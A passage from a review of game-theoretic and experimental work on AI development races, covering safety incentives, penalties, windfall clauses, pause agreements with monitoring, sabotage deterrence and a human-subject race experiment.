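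The case for encouraging risk depends on safety being expensive. With $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, precautions cost each of two safe developers half its share of the market. If they cost a tenth, two safe developers would do better than two unsafe ones once $p$ exceeded 0.1. Conditional safety would spread once $p$ exceeded 0.05, so caution would be excessive only in the narrow range between these values.

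The payoffs for conditional safety also seem too high. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one is itself unsafe in every round after the first, so as the model is described, it should face nearly the full risk of a setback, but the payoff table gives it none. If we add the risk, conditional safety spreads only when the risk is above 0.5, the same threshold above which two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones. Han and his co-authors find the same match between thresholds in a variant where a setback wipes out both developers' earnings. With the risk added, the advice to encourage risk-taking depends on the effect of detection.

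### More than two teams

In the supporting calculations for *To regulate or not*, Han and his co-authors let $N$ teams race at once. In a short race, a safe team gets a share of the prize only if all the others are safe too, and that share is $B/N$. A single unsafe team takes everything, two split it, and so on. Adding up an unsafe team's payoffs over every possible number of unsafe teams, from 1 to $N$, gives the condition for safety to spread:

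$$p > 1-\frac{1}{kN\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{N}\right)}.$$

With $k = 1.5$, the upper threshold is 0.78 for two teams, 0.88 for three, 0.94 for five and 0.98 for ten. The lower threshold stays at 0.33 because all the teams split the same prize whether they are all safe or all unsafe. The dilemma zone therefore grows as teams are added, until it covers almost the whole range above 0.33.

In a long race, adding teams makes safety less worthwhile, because each team bears the full safety cost but gets a smaller share of the market. Without detection, safety is better for the teams as a group only if $p$ exceeds $Nc/b$. With $b = 6$ and $c = 1$, this threshold is 0.33 for two teams and 0.83 for five. With six or more teams, the total safety cost equals or exceeds the market benefit, so the teams never do better by all being safe.

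### Rivals with unequal connections

In the models so far, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* places up to about a thousand developers on a network. Each developer races only its neighbors, adds up its payoffs from those races, and may copy the strategy of a random neighbor. The simulations include only two strategies, always safe and always unsafe.

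Almost nothing changes on a square grid, whether each developer has four neighbors or eight. In networks where most developers have few connections and a few hubs have very many, unsafe development in a short race becomes less common throughout most of the dilemma zone, though some need for regulation remains. The effect is stronger when a developer's rivals are often also rivals of one another.

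The likely reason is that hubs earn a lot in total, so their neighbors copy them. With the payoffs in the table above and $p = 0.5$, a safe hub whose 50 neighbors have all copied it earns 2,500. If it turns unsafe, it earns 3,750 at first, but its payoff falls to 1,875 once its neighbors copy it again. A developer with two neighbors can earn at most 150, so it has little influence.

This explanation fits another result in the paper, that the benefit of unequal connections almost disappears when the simulations divide each developer's payoff by its number of neighbors. The benefit thus depends on developers copying whoever earns the most in total. If they instead copied whoever earns the most per project, hubs would lose their special influence.

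The simulations also convert some developers, starting with the best connected (the hubs), into "zealots" who always develop safely. In the dilemma zone of a short race, unsafe development drops sharply as the hubs are converted. Further conversions bring smaller gains, which soon level off. In a long race, converting the largest hub alone, one developer in a thousand, is usually enough to make the whole population safe.

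This could help a regulator with limited resources, which might focus on a few influential companies. But a single zealot in a long race stops unsafe development even when the risk is so low that developers would do better without precautions. In long races without zealots, unequal connections sometimes make unsafe development more common at levels of risk where developers would do better to be safe.

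### Penalties and rewards from other developers

Developers may also try to influence one another directly. They can report a careless rival or refuse to work with it, and they can share knowledge or staff with a careful one. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, add strategies of this kind to the short race. (Other extensions of the model allow developers to make voluntary commitments.)

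A punishing developer is always safe. If its rival was unsafe in the previous round, it slows the rival by $x$ steps per round, which also slows the punisher. Suppose both slow down by the same amount. If $x$ is at least $k$, neither can ever finish, and punishers spread against unsafe developers throughout the dilemma zone. With a smaller $x$ and a race of many rounds, punishers spread if

$$p > 1-\frac{1}{3k-2x}.$$

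The formula here corrects the published condition, which has a product where the preceding step implies a quotient. With $k = 1.5$, the threshold falls from 0.78 without punishment to 0.67 if $x = 0.75$ and to 0.60 if $x = 1$.

The punishment works even though the punisher loses as much speed as its rival and the unsafe developer still wins. This result also depends on counting payoffs per round. A slower race spreads the same prize over more rounds, which makes winning less attractive. Developers that cared only about the total prize would ignore a punishment that didn't change the winner.

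A punishment that slows the punisher a little and its rival a lot lets the punisher win the race. Such punishment is useful in the dilemma zone, but it can suppress unsafe development in the innovation zone, where developers earn more without precautions. Han and colleagues call this suppression over-regulation.

Rewarding developers are also always safe. They speed up safe rivals by $x$ at a cost of $y$ to their own speed, and they spread against unsafe developers if

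$$p > 1-\frac{1+x-y}{3k}.$$

A reward therefore helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If $x = 3$ and $y = 1.5$, the threshold is 0.44. But ordinary safe developers always do better than rewarding ones, because they accept help without giving any. Rewarding developers displace unsafe ones, ordinary safe developers then displace the rewarding ones, and unsafe developers can then return. Rewarding developers stay rare, but they make safe development more common.

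Han and colleagues find that punishment reduces unsafe development at least as much as rewards do in most of the dilemma zone. Rewards are better when the giver gives up a lot and the recipient gains far more than that. Rewards also avoid over-regulation in the innovation zone. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when the size of the risk is unknown, and punishment when the risk is clearly high. If both strategies are available, punishers displace rewarders, because they receive rewards without giving any.

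### Users who check and regulators who fine

Later models add users and regulators. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) treats users, developers and regulators as separate populations. It finds that safe development and user trust require regulators to have their own incentives to regulate well. With such incentives, some safe development emerges as long as the AI isn't too risky for users. Alternatively, users can make their trust depend on how effective the regulators are, which works if regulation isn't too expensive.

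The press might help regulate AI developers. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), bad coverage damages the reputation of unsafe developers. This can lead to safe development, but it fails if the coverage is unreliable or if following the news or making products safe costs too much.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when users tire of checking on developers. In its model, a user and a developer meet for ten rounds, and a user who trusts the developer checks on it less often. Each round, a safe product gives the user a payoff of 4, while an unsafe one gives −0.8. The developer receives 4 whenever the user adopts its product. Making the product safe reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5, and selling an unsafe one brings a penalty.

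If the penalty is only 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, while a safe one earns 3.5. A user who checks will abandon an unsafe product after the first round, which cuts the unsafe developer's average over the ten rounds to 0.39, a much larger loss than the penalty. If everyone is willing to try the product, safety is therefore more profitable when more than about 11 percent of users check.

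Users have little reason to keep checking once products are safe. In Bashir and colleagues' simulations with this small penalty, developers become fully safe if checking reduces users' payoffs only slightly. If each check reduces a user's payoff by 0.5, users stop checking, developers become unsafe, users start checking again, and the cycle repeats. If the reduction is 1, checking collapses, developers exploit users' trust, and users eventually give up on the technology.

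A penalty larger than the cost of safety removes this problem, because developers then stay safe even if all users trust them completely. But it may not revive a market that users have already left. When unsafe products harm users, the outcome in which nobody buys and developers remain unsafe is stable at any penalty. A developer without customers pays no fine, so switching to safety would cost it 0.5 and earn it nothing. To revive the market, a regulator also needs some users to try the product again, which cheap checks would make less risky.

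Bashir and colleagues' model, like the earlier one in which customers pay for safer AI, covers only harm to customers, not a disaster that hits everyone.

### Private setbacks, shared prizes and far-sighted laboratories

The most obvious weakness of the baseline race is its assumption that a setback hurts only the unsafe developer. Han and his co-authors test this assumption by having a setback also destroy some or all of the safe rival's earnings. In a short race, the boundaries of the three zones stay the same, but this is a weak test because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has hardly any earnings to destroy.

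The boundaries do move if a disaster causes losses beyond the earnings from the race. Suppose that it also makes each of the two racers lose 100 per round. With $k = 1.5$ and a prize worth 100 per step, safety is better for both once $p$ exceeds 0.14, and it spreads once $p$ exceeds 0.54. Both thresholds are lower than in the baseline, because two safe developers avoid the extra loss.

The result is worse if the disaster hits every developer in the population, because developers copy those who earn more than they do, and a shared loss doesn't change the differences in their earnings. Unsafe development then spreads at risks up to 0.78, as in the baseline, even though safety becomes better for everyone at a much lower risk. The harm cancels out for much the same reason as in Tan's suicide region. Like Choi and colleagues' model, this one is better suited to accidents that companies survive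 and others can observe.

The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) raises a different objection, that existing models mostly assume a winner-takes-all race, while real developers may also cooperate on safety tests or agree to share extraordinary profits. In the baseline model, if a successful unsafe winner had to give a quarter of the prize to a safe loser, the threshold for safety to spread would fall from 0.78 to 0.67, which would shrink the dilemma zone but not remove it.

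The evolutionary approach may also be a poor fit for the largest laboratories. There are only a few of them, and they employ people to think about what their rivals will do. A population of a hundred developers that copy one another over many races looks more like the wider industry building AI products.

Han and his co-authors show that their short-race results also hold when imitation is much weaker, when more teams race, and when a developer caught being unsafe loses several rounds of market benefits. Developers have no foresight in any of these checks. Bashir and colleagues replace imitation with reinforcement learning, in which each developer and user learns by trial and error from its own experience. The results support their main conclusions, but the developers and users still learn only from past rounds and don't plan ahead.

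We can find out how much planning would change by treating the short race as an ordinary two-player game. Both developers being safe is a Nash equilibrium if an unsafe developer would earn less against a safe one than it would by being safe too. This requires

$$p > 1-\frac{1}{2k},$$

or 0.67 with $k = 1.5$. Two far-sighted developers that trusted each other could therefore stay safe at risks between 0.67 and 0.78, where copying leads to unsafe development. Between 0.33 and 0.67 they would still face a prisoner's dilemma. Foresight would help them more if a safe developer could catch up after noticing that its rival had cut corners, but in this model the first round of unsafe work already decides the race.

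## Bargains and agreements between rivals

Developers have a reason to make an agreement if each would be careful as long as its rivals were too. In the 2016 model's example of two teams with an enmity of 1, µ = 1 and no information about capabilities, each team's expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.50 if both kept to full safety instead of racing.

### Why a promise is not enough

In this example, a team's best reply to a fully careful rival is to cut its safety level to 0.82. If both teams promise full safety and only B makes this cut, B's expected payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.54 and A's falls to 0.33.

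A can foresee this and cut its own safety too, so the agreement fails and both teams return to a safety level of 0.5. This is a commitment problem because both teams want the agreement, but each would break it if the other kept it, and each knows this about the other.

Cheating gains B only 0.044, so a fine of 5 percent of the prize would deter it if B were certain to pay. If inspectors caught one cheat in four, the fine would have to be about 18 percent. But a team that has just won a decisive race may be too powerful to fine. If only cheats who lost could be fined, the fine would have to be about 14 percent of the prize even if inspectors caught everyone who cheated.

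In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace themselves without outside enforcement because each can respond when the other speeds up. Teams that choose only once cannot respond this way, so they need an agreement that changes the payoffs.

### Sharing the prize

The teams could agree that the winner will give part of the prize to the loser. In the example above, promising one third is enough to make full safety an equilibrium. The winner then keeps two thirds, so losing is worth half as much as winning rather than nothing. This has the same effect on the teams' choices as cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5.

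For two teams with an original enmity of 1, a promised share $\sigma$ reduces the effective enmity to

$$e' = \frac{1-2\sigma}{1-\sigma}.$$

Putting this into the no-information formula gives the following results.

| Share promised to the loser | Effective enmity | Safety level | Each team's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1/10 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 1/4 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
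| 1/3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

A team that cut its safety level to 0.82 would now expect a payoff of 0.47 instead of 0.50. The agreement doesn't require safety monitoring, but someone has to enforce the winner's payment.

The prize must be divided more equally when there are more teams. With five teams, the promise produces full safety only if each loser gets at least 19 percent of the prize, which leaves the winner with at most 24 percent.

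The required share also depends on what the teams know. If both capabilities are public, a promise of one third leaves a 42 percent risk of disaster, because close rivals are still tempted to cut corners. But a leader that knows its lead, $\Delta$, can offer just enough to remove the temptation. For leads below 1, the leader then keeps

$$\frac{1}{2-\Delta}$$

of the prize and wins it safely. Without the offer, its safety level and its expected payoff would both be $\Delta$, which is always lower. With a lead of 0.1, for example, it would give away 47 percent of the prize and raise its own expected payoff from 0.10 to 0.53.

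In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, equal sharing between the leader and the follower would also remove their hurry to deploy AGI first, because the leader would bear the cost of deployment and gain nothing over its rival.

### The windfall clause

Rival firms may not want to pay each other. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which firms commit to donate much of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues add this clause to the 2016 model by having the winner donate a share $\tau$ of the prize. The donation enmity $d$ measures how much less firms value a donated prize than one they keep. At $d = 0$, they value both equally, and at $d = 1$, they consider a donation as bad as a disaster.

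If the winner's AI succeeds, the payoffs become

$$\text{winner: } 1-\tau d, \qquad \text{loser: } (1-\tau)(1-e)+\tau(1-d).$$

The donated part of the prize is worth the same to both firms, so they compete only for the rest. The effective enmity falls to

$$e' = e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}.$$

In the example with an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, suppose $d$ is 0.4. If the firms don't know any capabilities, a pledge of 62.5 percent reduces the effective enmity to 0.5, and both take full precautions. Each then expects a payoff of 0.56, compared with 0.50 under a plain safety agreement, because the loser values the donation more than its rival's profits.

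A firm that signs alone gives up profits without binding its competitors. Bova and colleagues therefore make the clause take effect only if every firm signs, an arrangement economists call an assurance contract. A firm then only has to compare everyone signing with nobody signing. If everyone pledges the whole prize, the race is safe and each firm gets $1-d$. Signing is worthwhile if this is more than the firm would expect from racing.

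With the racing payoff of 0.25, firms would pledge everything as long as $d$ was at most 0.75. If they expected to learn everyone's capabilities before choosing their safety levels, the racing payoff would fall to 0.17 and the limit on $d$ would rise to 0.83. Bova and colleagues find that firms will also give up more for safety when higher enmity, more competitors or a lower µ makes the race more dangerous. They warn against making a race more dangerous on purpose to get firms to sign, since the negotiations might fail.

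In some races, firms would sign even though they would rather see a rival win than donate the prize. With two firms, public capabilities, µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the limit on $d$ is 0.56. A firm with $d$ at this limit dislikes donating slightly more than losing, but dislikes a 42 percent risk of disaster more than either.

The leader might want to withdraw once it learns that it is ahead. Bova and colleagues argue that firms would rarely have a strong reason to do so, because the clause is often even more attractive once capabilities are known. This argument is based on averages, and the results for individual races are less reassuring. In their main example (two firms, µ = 2, an enmity of 0.5), a full pledge at $d = 0.4$ gives the leader a payoff of 0.6. Without the pledge, its expected payoff would equal its safety level, which is above 0.6 whenever its lead is more than 0.3, as it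 is in 72 percent of races.

These withdrawals would cost the good causes a lot of money but reduce safety only a little. A leader withdraws only when its lead already allows it to be fairly careful, so the clause still covers close races. If leaders were free to leave, the risk of disaster would be about 3 percent, compared with 23 percent with no clause at all.

A bigger problem is that the winner might refuse to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with an enormous windfall might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If its rivals expect that, the pledge doesn't reduce their incentive to win. The model also assumes that firms can divide the prize, agree on how much the donations are worth, and can all be persuaded to sign. Bova and colleagues leave international clauses, and clauses that bind competitors other than firms, to later work.

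### Sharing knowledge

States could bargain without dividing the final prize. In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft marked preliminary, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which a laggard stops pursuing one technology and the leader shares its other discoveries. They take the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology.

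Two states accumulate discoveries in "basic AI", which bring immediate benefits. One discovery will eventually turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, but nobody knows in advance which one. The winner then gains in every later period and the loser suffers a loss. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs money and may cause a failure that harms both states.

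Under the pact, only the leading state does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts doing research, both abandon the pact for good. The leader benefits because it is sure to reach transformative AI first, while the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. Both suffer fewer failures because only one state is running risky experiments.

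The pact enforces itself only if neither state would do better by racing. How the gap affects this depends on the benefits from basic AI:

- If they are low, a large enough gap prevents a race. The laggard either accepts the pact or gives up without one, because it has so little chance of winning.
- If they are in a middle range, the gap must be neither too small nor too large. Even a distant laggard would do research if it got no help, so the leader has to offer something to stop it.
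- If they are too high, no gap prevents a race.

In one example from the middle range, the pact works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one behind, it would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather race than share.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. They show numerically that it appears when discoveries are frequent, each has only a small chance of being the transformative one, and the stakes of winning are high. High stakes contribute to the effect because they make the leader more afraid of losing. If the penalty for losing in the example falls from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would never offer it.

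Paying the laggard in cash may work less well than sharing knowledge with it. A lump sum gives the laggard no reason to stay out of the race once it has the money. With regular payments, the laggard falls further behind each time the leader makes a discovery, until it can no longer threaten to race and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and resumes research earlier, while it still has a chance. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a broken promise. Cash can still work where discoveries are rare, because the payments would last a long time, and in some cases only cash works.

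The pact in *The IAEA Solution* can also survive without perfect monitoring. If the laggard can do research in secret, it may still decide that the chance of winning doesn't justify the cost of the research and the risk of a failure that would expose it. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the states can agree on a fixed schedule of one transfer every few periods. This arrangement may collapse by accident, because a leader that has run out of discoveries to share looks the same as one that is cheating.

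In the earlier example from the 2016 model, publishing a method let the rival catch up and made the leader less careful. Stafford and Trager avoid that problem by having the leader share only older discoveries, at the same rate as it makes new ones, so the gap stays the same. But real knowledge doesn't come in equal units, so two states could easily disagree about whether the gap had changed.

The pact also improves safety less than one would expect from its name. States in the model don't choose a safety level, and transformative AI harms only the state that loses the race. The leader still builds the AI under the pact, so if the main danger is that the winner loses control of it, the pact helps only by giving the winner more time to be careful. Stafford and Trager note that a total ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies.

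### Safety pledges with penalties

Some extensions of the evolutionary race model let developers make voluntary safety commitments and punish those who break them. The short-race payoffs in *To regulate or not* are enough to work out when such a commitment could succeed.

Suppose a developer can pledge to be safe against any rival that has made the same pledge, while remaining free to be unsafe against others. With the prize and the speed gain of 1.5 used earlier, two developers that keep the pledge earn 50 per round each. If either has not signed, both are unsafe and expect $75(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of a setback. Signing is worthwhile when $p$ is above one third, which is where the dilemma zone begins. In the innovation zone below it, developers don't sign, so a voluntary pledge avoids the loss that a compulsory rule would cause.

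Some developers might sign and then cheat. A cheat earns $150(1-p)$ against an honest signer and $75(1-p)$ against another cheat, minus a penalty $F$ per round in both cases. Honest signers earn 50 against each other and nothing against a cheat. They spread in the population if

$$F > 112.5(1-p)-25.$$

At $p = 0.5$, the penalty must exceed 31. A penalty of 50, which equals everything an honest signer earns from another, is enough throughout the dilemma zone. If inspectors catch only half the cheats, the penalty must be twice as large.

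Arranging and monitoring the pledge also costs money. If each signer pays 5 per round, developers sign only when $p$ is above 0.4. Before the race begins, they also need to know who has signed, because a developer that is safe against an unsafe rival in the first round has already lost. Honest signers spread in this example because of penalties, which the White House Accord does not have.

### A pause between two states

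States have no court that could impose such a penalty, so each must rely on its own response if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which a leader and a follower both pause AI capability work but continue safety research. If one secretly resumes capability work and its rival finds out in time, the rival can restart its own program.

Each country's payoff combines the value it gets from survival and from strategic control, the cost of its program, and the chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that this chance is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if only one advances and 40 percent if both do. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

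| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time, and 1.0 if its rival does and restarts. Let $m$ be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce and $w$ the number of months in which a response would still help. The chance that the cheat escapes is $e^{-mw}$, where $e$ is the mathematical constant. Cheating doesn't pay if

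$$3.2\,e^{-mw}+1.0\,(1-e^{-mw}) \le 2.5, \qquad \text{or} \qquad mw \ge 0.383.$$

A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating because a country loses so much if the agreement ends. But monitoring reduces each country's payoff by $27m$ in the example, and neither will accept a reduction greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

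At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and it has less to copy as it gets closer. Both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that cheats later can catch up faster, even though the visible gap has not changed.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
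|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree. Committing both countries to equal safety research extends the agreement to month 25.5, since it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Gan uses the model to test a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause for five years, which is longer than any of these limits. In the model, an agreement that also stopped the growth of computing power would remove the reason for the deadline.

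Countries that are more evenly matched have less time to respond to cheating. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not begin at the original monitoring cost. If the two were equally capable, a country that cheated would take the lead at once, so an agreement could work only if a small lead was useless. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard also refuses the agreement when it is too close to the leader. Both models find that agreement is hardest for nearly equal rivals, even though they have the most to fear from a race.

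The threat to restart must also be believable. Gan's payoffs make a race better than watching the rival advance alone (1.0 against 0.6). But in a scenario with much higher risks that Gan uses elsewhere, a race begun at the start of the pause would carry an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather keep waiting than join that race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. The leader's threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, so the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At the lower risk that Gan considers, the threat is believable immediately, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only 0.1 months.

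In this model, the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter cheating would still leave a country that cheated anyway with a 68 percent chance of escaping detection until it was too late. A government whose rival might take irrational risks would therefore have little reason to feel safe. Reducing that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

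Gan assumes that overtaking the leader even briefly is decisive. In the scenario, however, a leader that waited until the scheduled end of the 36-month pause would still be first to build an AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If only being first to build that AI mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating. The benefit of pausing is uncertain too. A 24-month mutual pause reduces the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent if the first country to finish ends the danger for both, but the chance is 79 percent if the follower's program stays dangerous until it also finishes.

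*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a simpler argument that also links stability to the lead a country could gain by cheating. An agreement that relies on verification can be stable even though either country can quit suddenly. The other country can quit just as suddenly once it detects the breach, so the first gains little. This reasoning fails if a country can compromise the verification itself.

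### Threats of sabotage

A country that discovers a breach could attack its rival's project instead of restarting its own. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Their methods range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

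A short calculation shows what the threat requires. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival succeeded. Sabotage works with probability $q$ and costs $K$, including the rival's retaliation. The threat is believable if

$$100q > K.$$

A cyberattack that works 80 percent of the time and costs 10 passes this test easily. If better security cuts its chance of success to 5 percent, it no longer passes. A missile strike that works 90 percent of the time is worthwhile only if the war it might start would cost less than 90. The rival must also expect sabotage to make its project unprofitable. If the project costs 30 and success is worth 100, the rival gives it up only when $q$ is above 70 percent.

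Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think mutual deterrence has an advantage over a race because it slows both sides down. But they write that it could fail if better monitoring and more secure AI projects made covert sabotage infeasible, leaving only the threat of ballistic missile attacks, which they consider dangerously unstable.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* identifies another weakness. Nuclear deterrence relies on the victim's ability to strike back after an attack. If the first state to build AGI dominates every other state, its rivals can't retaliate after it succeeds. They therefore have to sabotage the project before it is finished, when they may be unsure how close it is to completion.

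In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability depends on whether rivals have enough visibility into each other's work and enough ability to sabotage it. States could let each other inspect certain activities, as they did with reconnaissance flights under the Treaty on Open Skies. They could also reduce their AI infrastructure so that a secret project would take longer, which would lengthen the response window in Gan's model too. Sabotage might help even where the threat to restart in Gan's model isn't believable, because a state can stop its rival's project without joining a race that might kill everyone.

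A rival's progress may be very hard to judge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two states could therefore both expect to win a war. A state might also attack because it wrongly believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

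### Promising not to use an advantage

The leader might prevent such an attack by promising to treat its rival well after succeeding. Suppose total control is worth 100, and a war now would give each state an even chance of getting it but reduce each state's payoff by 10. Each would then expect 40 from war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40.

If the leader promises its rival 45 after building a decisive AI, the rival should accept only if it thinks the leader is at least 89 percent likely to keep its word, assuming the rival gets nothing if the leader breaks it. If the leader raises the offer to 60, the most it would give up to avoid a war, the rival still needs to be at least 67 percent sure. Below that level of trust, no offer can prevent an attack, although both states would prefer a deal.

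*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise credible. Reassuring a rival would be hard if it were almost certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them, and the paper suggests that this might take significant policy effort and technical breakthroughs. The paper considers an uncertain rival more realistic, and in that case even partial reassurance might prevent a war. In the example above, a rival that was 60 percent sure the United States would keep its promise would need only a little more confidence, while one that was 5 percent sure would need much more.

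### Can rivals divide a decisive prize?

Most of these bargains assume that the winner can give up part of what it wins, as it could with profits. Emery-Xu and colleagues object that a race for a powerful new technology may suddenly shift power to whoever finishes first. They argue that it then makes little sense to treat the outcome as something to be divided, as political scientists often do when they model war. A decisive military advantage, for example, would be hard to divide between states.

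Rivals may not need to divide the prize to reach an agreement, since two arrangements work even if the winner takes everything. In the first example, two teams that both take full precautions share only the chance of winning, and each still does twice as well as in a race. This requires a way to check safety levels while the teams compete. In Stafford and Trager's pact, the laggard gives up the prize in return for other technology, which requires a suitable gap between the leader and the laggard.

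The advantage may also be less decisive than the objection assumes. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a state's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligent AI. Others think espionage would soon erase any lead. If the loser kept its nuclear weapons, it could still punish a winner that broke its promises, and the two could bargain over the benefits of AI as states do over territory or trade.

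If the advantage is decisive, the division matters less than what would make the winner respect it. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself allow countries to make binding commitments. An AI system that reliably carried out an agreed division would solve the problem in principle. But the rivals would have to build, inspect and trust the system before either of them won, and they could not trust it to enforce their agreement unless they could trust it to follow its developers' intentions.

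## Experiments with people and language models, and historical cases

The bargains in the previous section work only if rivals respond to prizes, risks and each other roughly as the models assume, and there is little direct evidence that they do. The Anh Han, who helped build the evolutionary race model, and Elias Fernández Domingos turned that model into a game for paid volunteers. They published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

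### A race between volunteers

Each volunteer represented an imaginary technology company and raced against one other person. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development without seeing each other's choice. A safe choice moved a company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps, and unsafe choices also earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared the prize.

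Unsafe moves put only the player who made them at risk, and only if that player won or tied. The player could then lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of the player's moves that had been unsafe. For example, with a maximum risk of 60 percent, a winner who had made unsafe moves half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

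Each point was worth 2 pence, so the prize was worth £2. Volunteers received a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes, and could earn up to £5 more from the race and a short gambling task. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific. Of these, 340 finished, and most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

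From the second round onward, players chose the unsafe move 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but they did not. In the evolutionary model, unsafe play almost disappears as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent, so people responded to risk far less than the model implies.

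The researchers added the 10 percent level later, after the first results surprised them. Simple tests show more unsafe play there than at the other two levels, but these tests assume that the two players in a pair act independently, when in fact each reacts to the other. The groups also differed in where the volunteers came from, with 69 percent from South Africa at the 10 percent level and 23 percent at the 60 percent level. In a regression that accounts for both problems, unsafe play does not differ significantly between the three levels.

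A version of the evolutionary model with much more randomness comes closer to what people did. In this version, players copy someone who earned 20 more points only 55 percent of the time. But adding randomness moves any prediction toward 50 percent unsafe play, and the observed rates are already near that, so the better fit is weak evidence for the model.

Some unsafe play made sense even at the highest risk. As in the 2016 model, the smallest lead decides the race. Against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe move gives a lead of half a step, which wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race, that move carries a 10 percent risk and raises a player's expected earnings from 59 points to 99. Being unsafe in every round would reduce expected earnings to 12 points.

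### What the players responded to

The rival's last move best predicted what a player would do next. If the rival had just been unsafe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Attitude to risk made no detectable difference to how likely players were to be unsafe in the race. The gambling task measured this attitude by having people pick one of six bets, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70.

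The effect of falling behind is much less certain than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to test for it, and found it while exploring the data after their main predictions had failed. The effect also depends on what happened in the previous round. The table shows what their fullest regression implies.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move for a player one step further behind |
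|---|---|
| Both safe | +34% |
| Only the rival unsafe | +8% |
| Only the player unsafe | −16% |
| Both unsafe | −19% |

The first figure is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.11). Simpler regressions, which assume the same effect in all four situations, show slightly more unsafe play among players who are ahead, though this could be chance. The effect of being ahead is hard to isolate partly because unsafe moves create leads, so habitually unsafe players tend to be ahead.

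Even if the effect is real, fear of losing may not be the cause. A player who is certain to lose the race cannot suffer a setback and earns more in every round by being unsafe. By contrast, the laggards who gamble in Stafford and colleagues' model accept a real chance of disaster because they would hate to lose.

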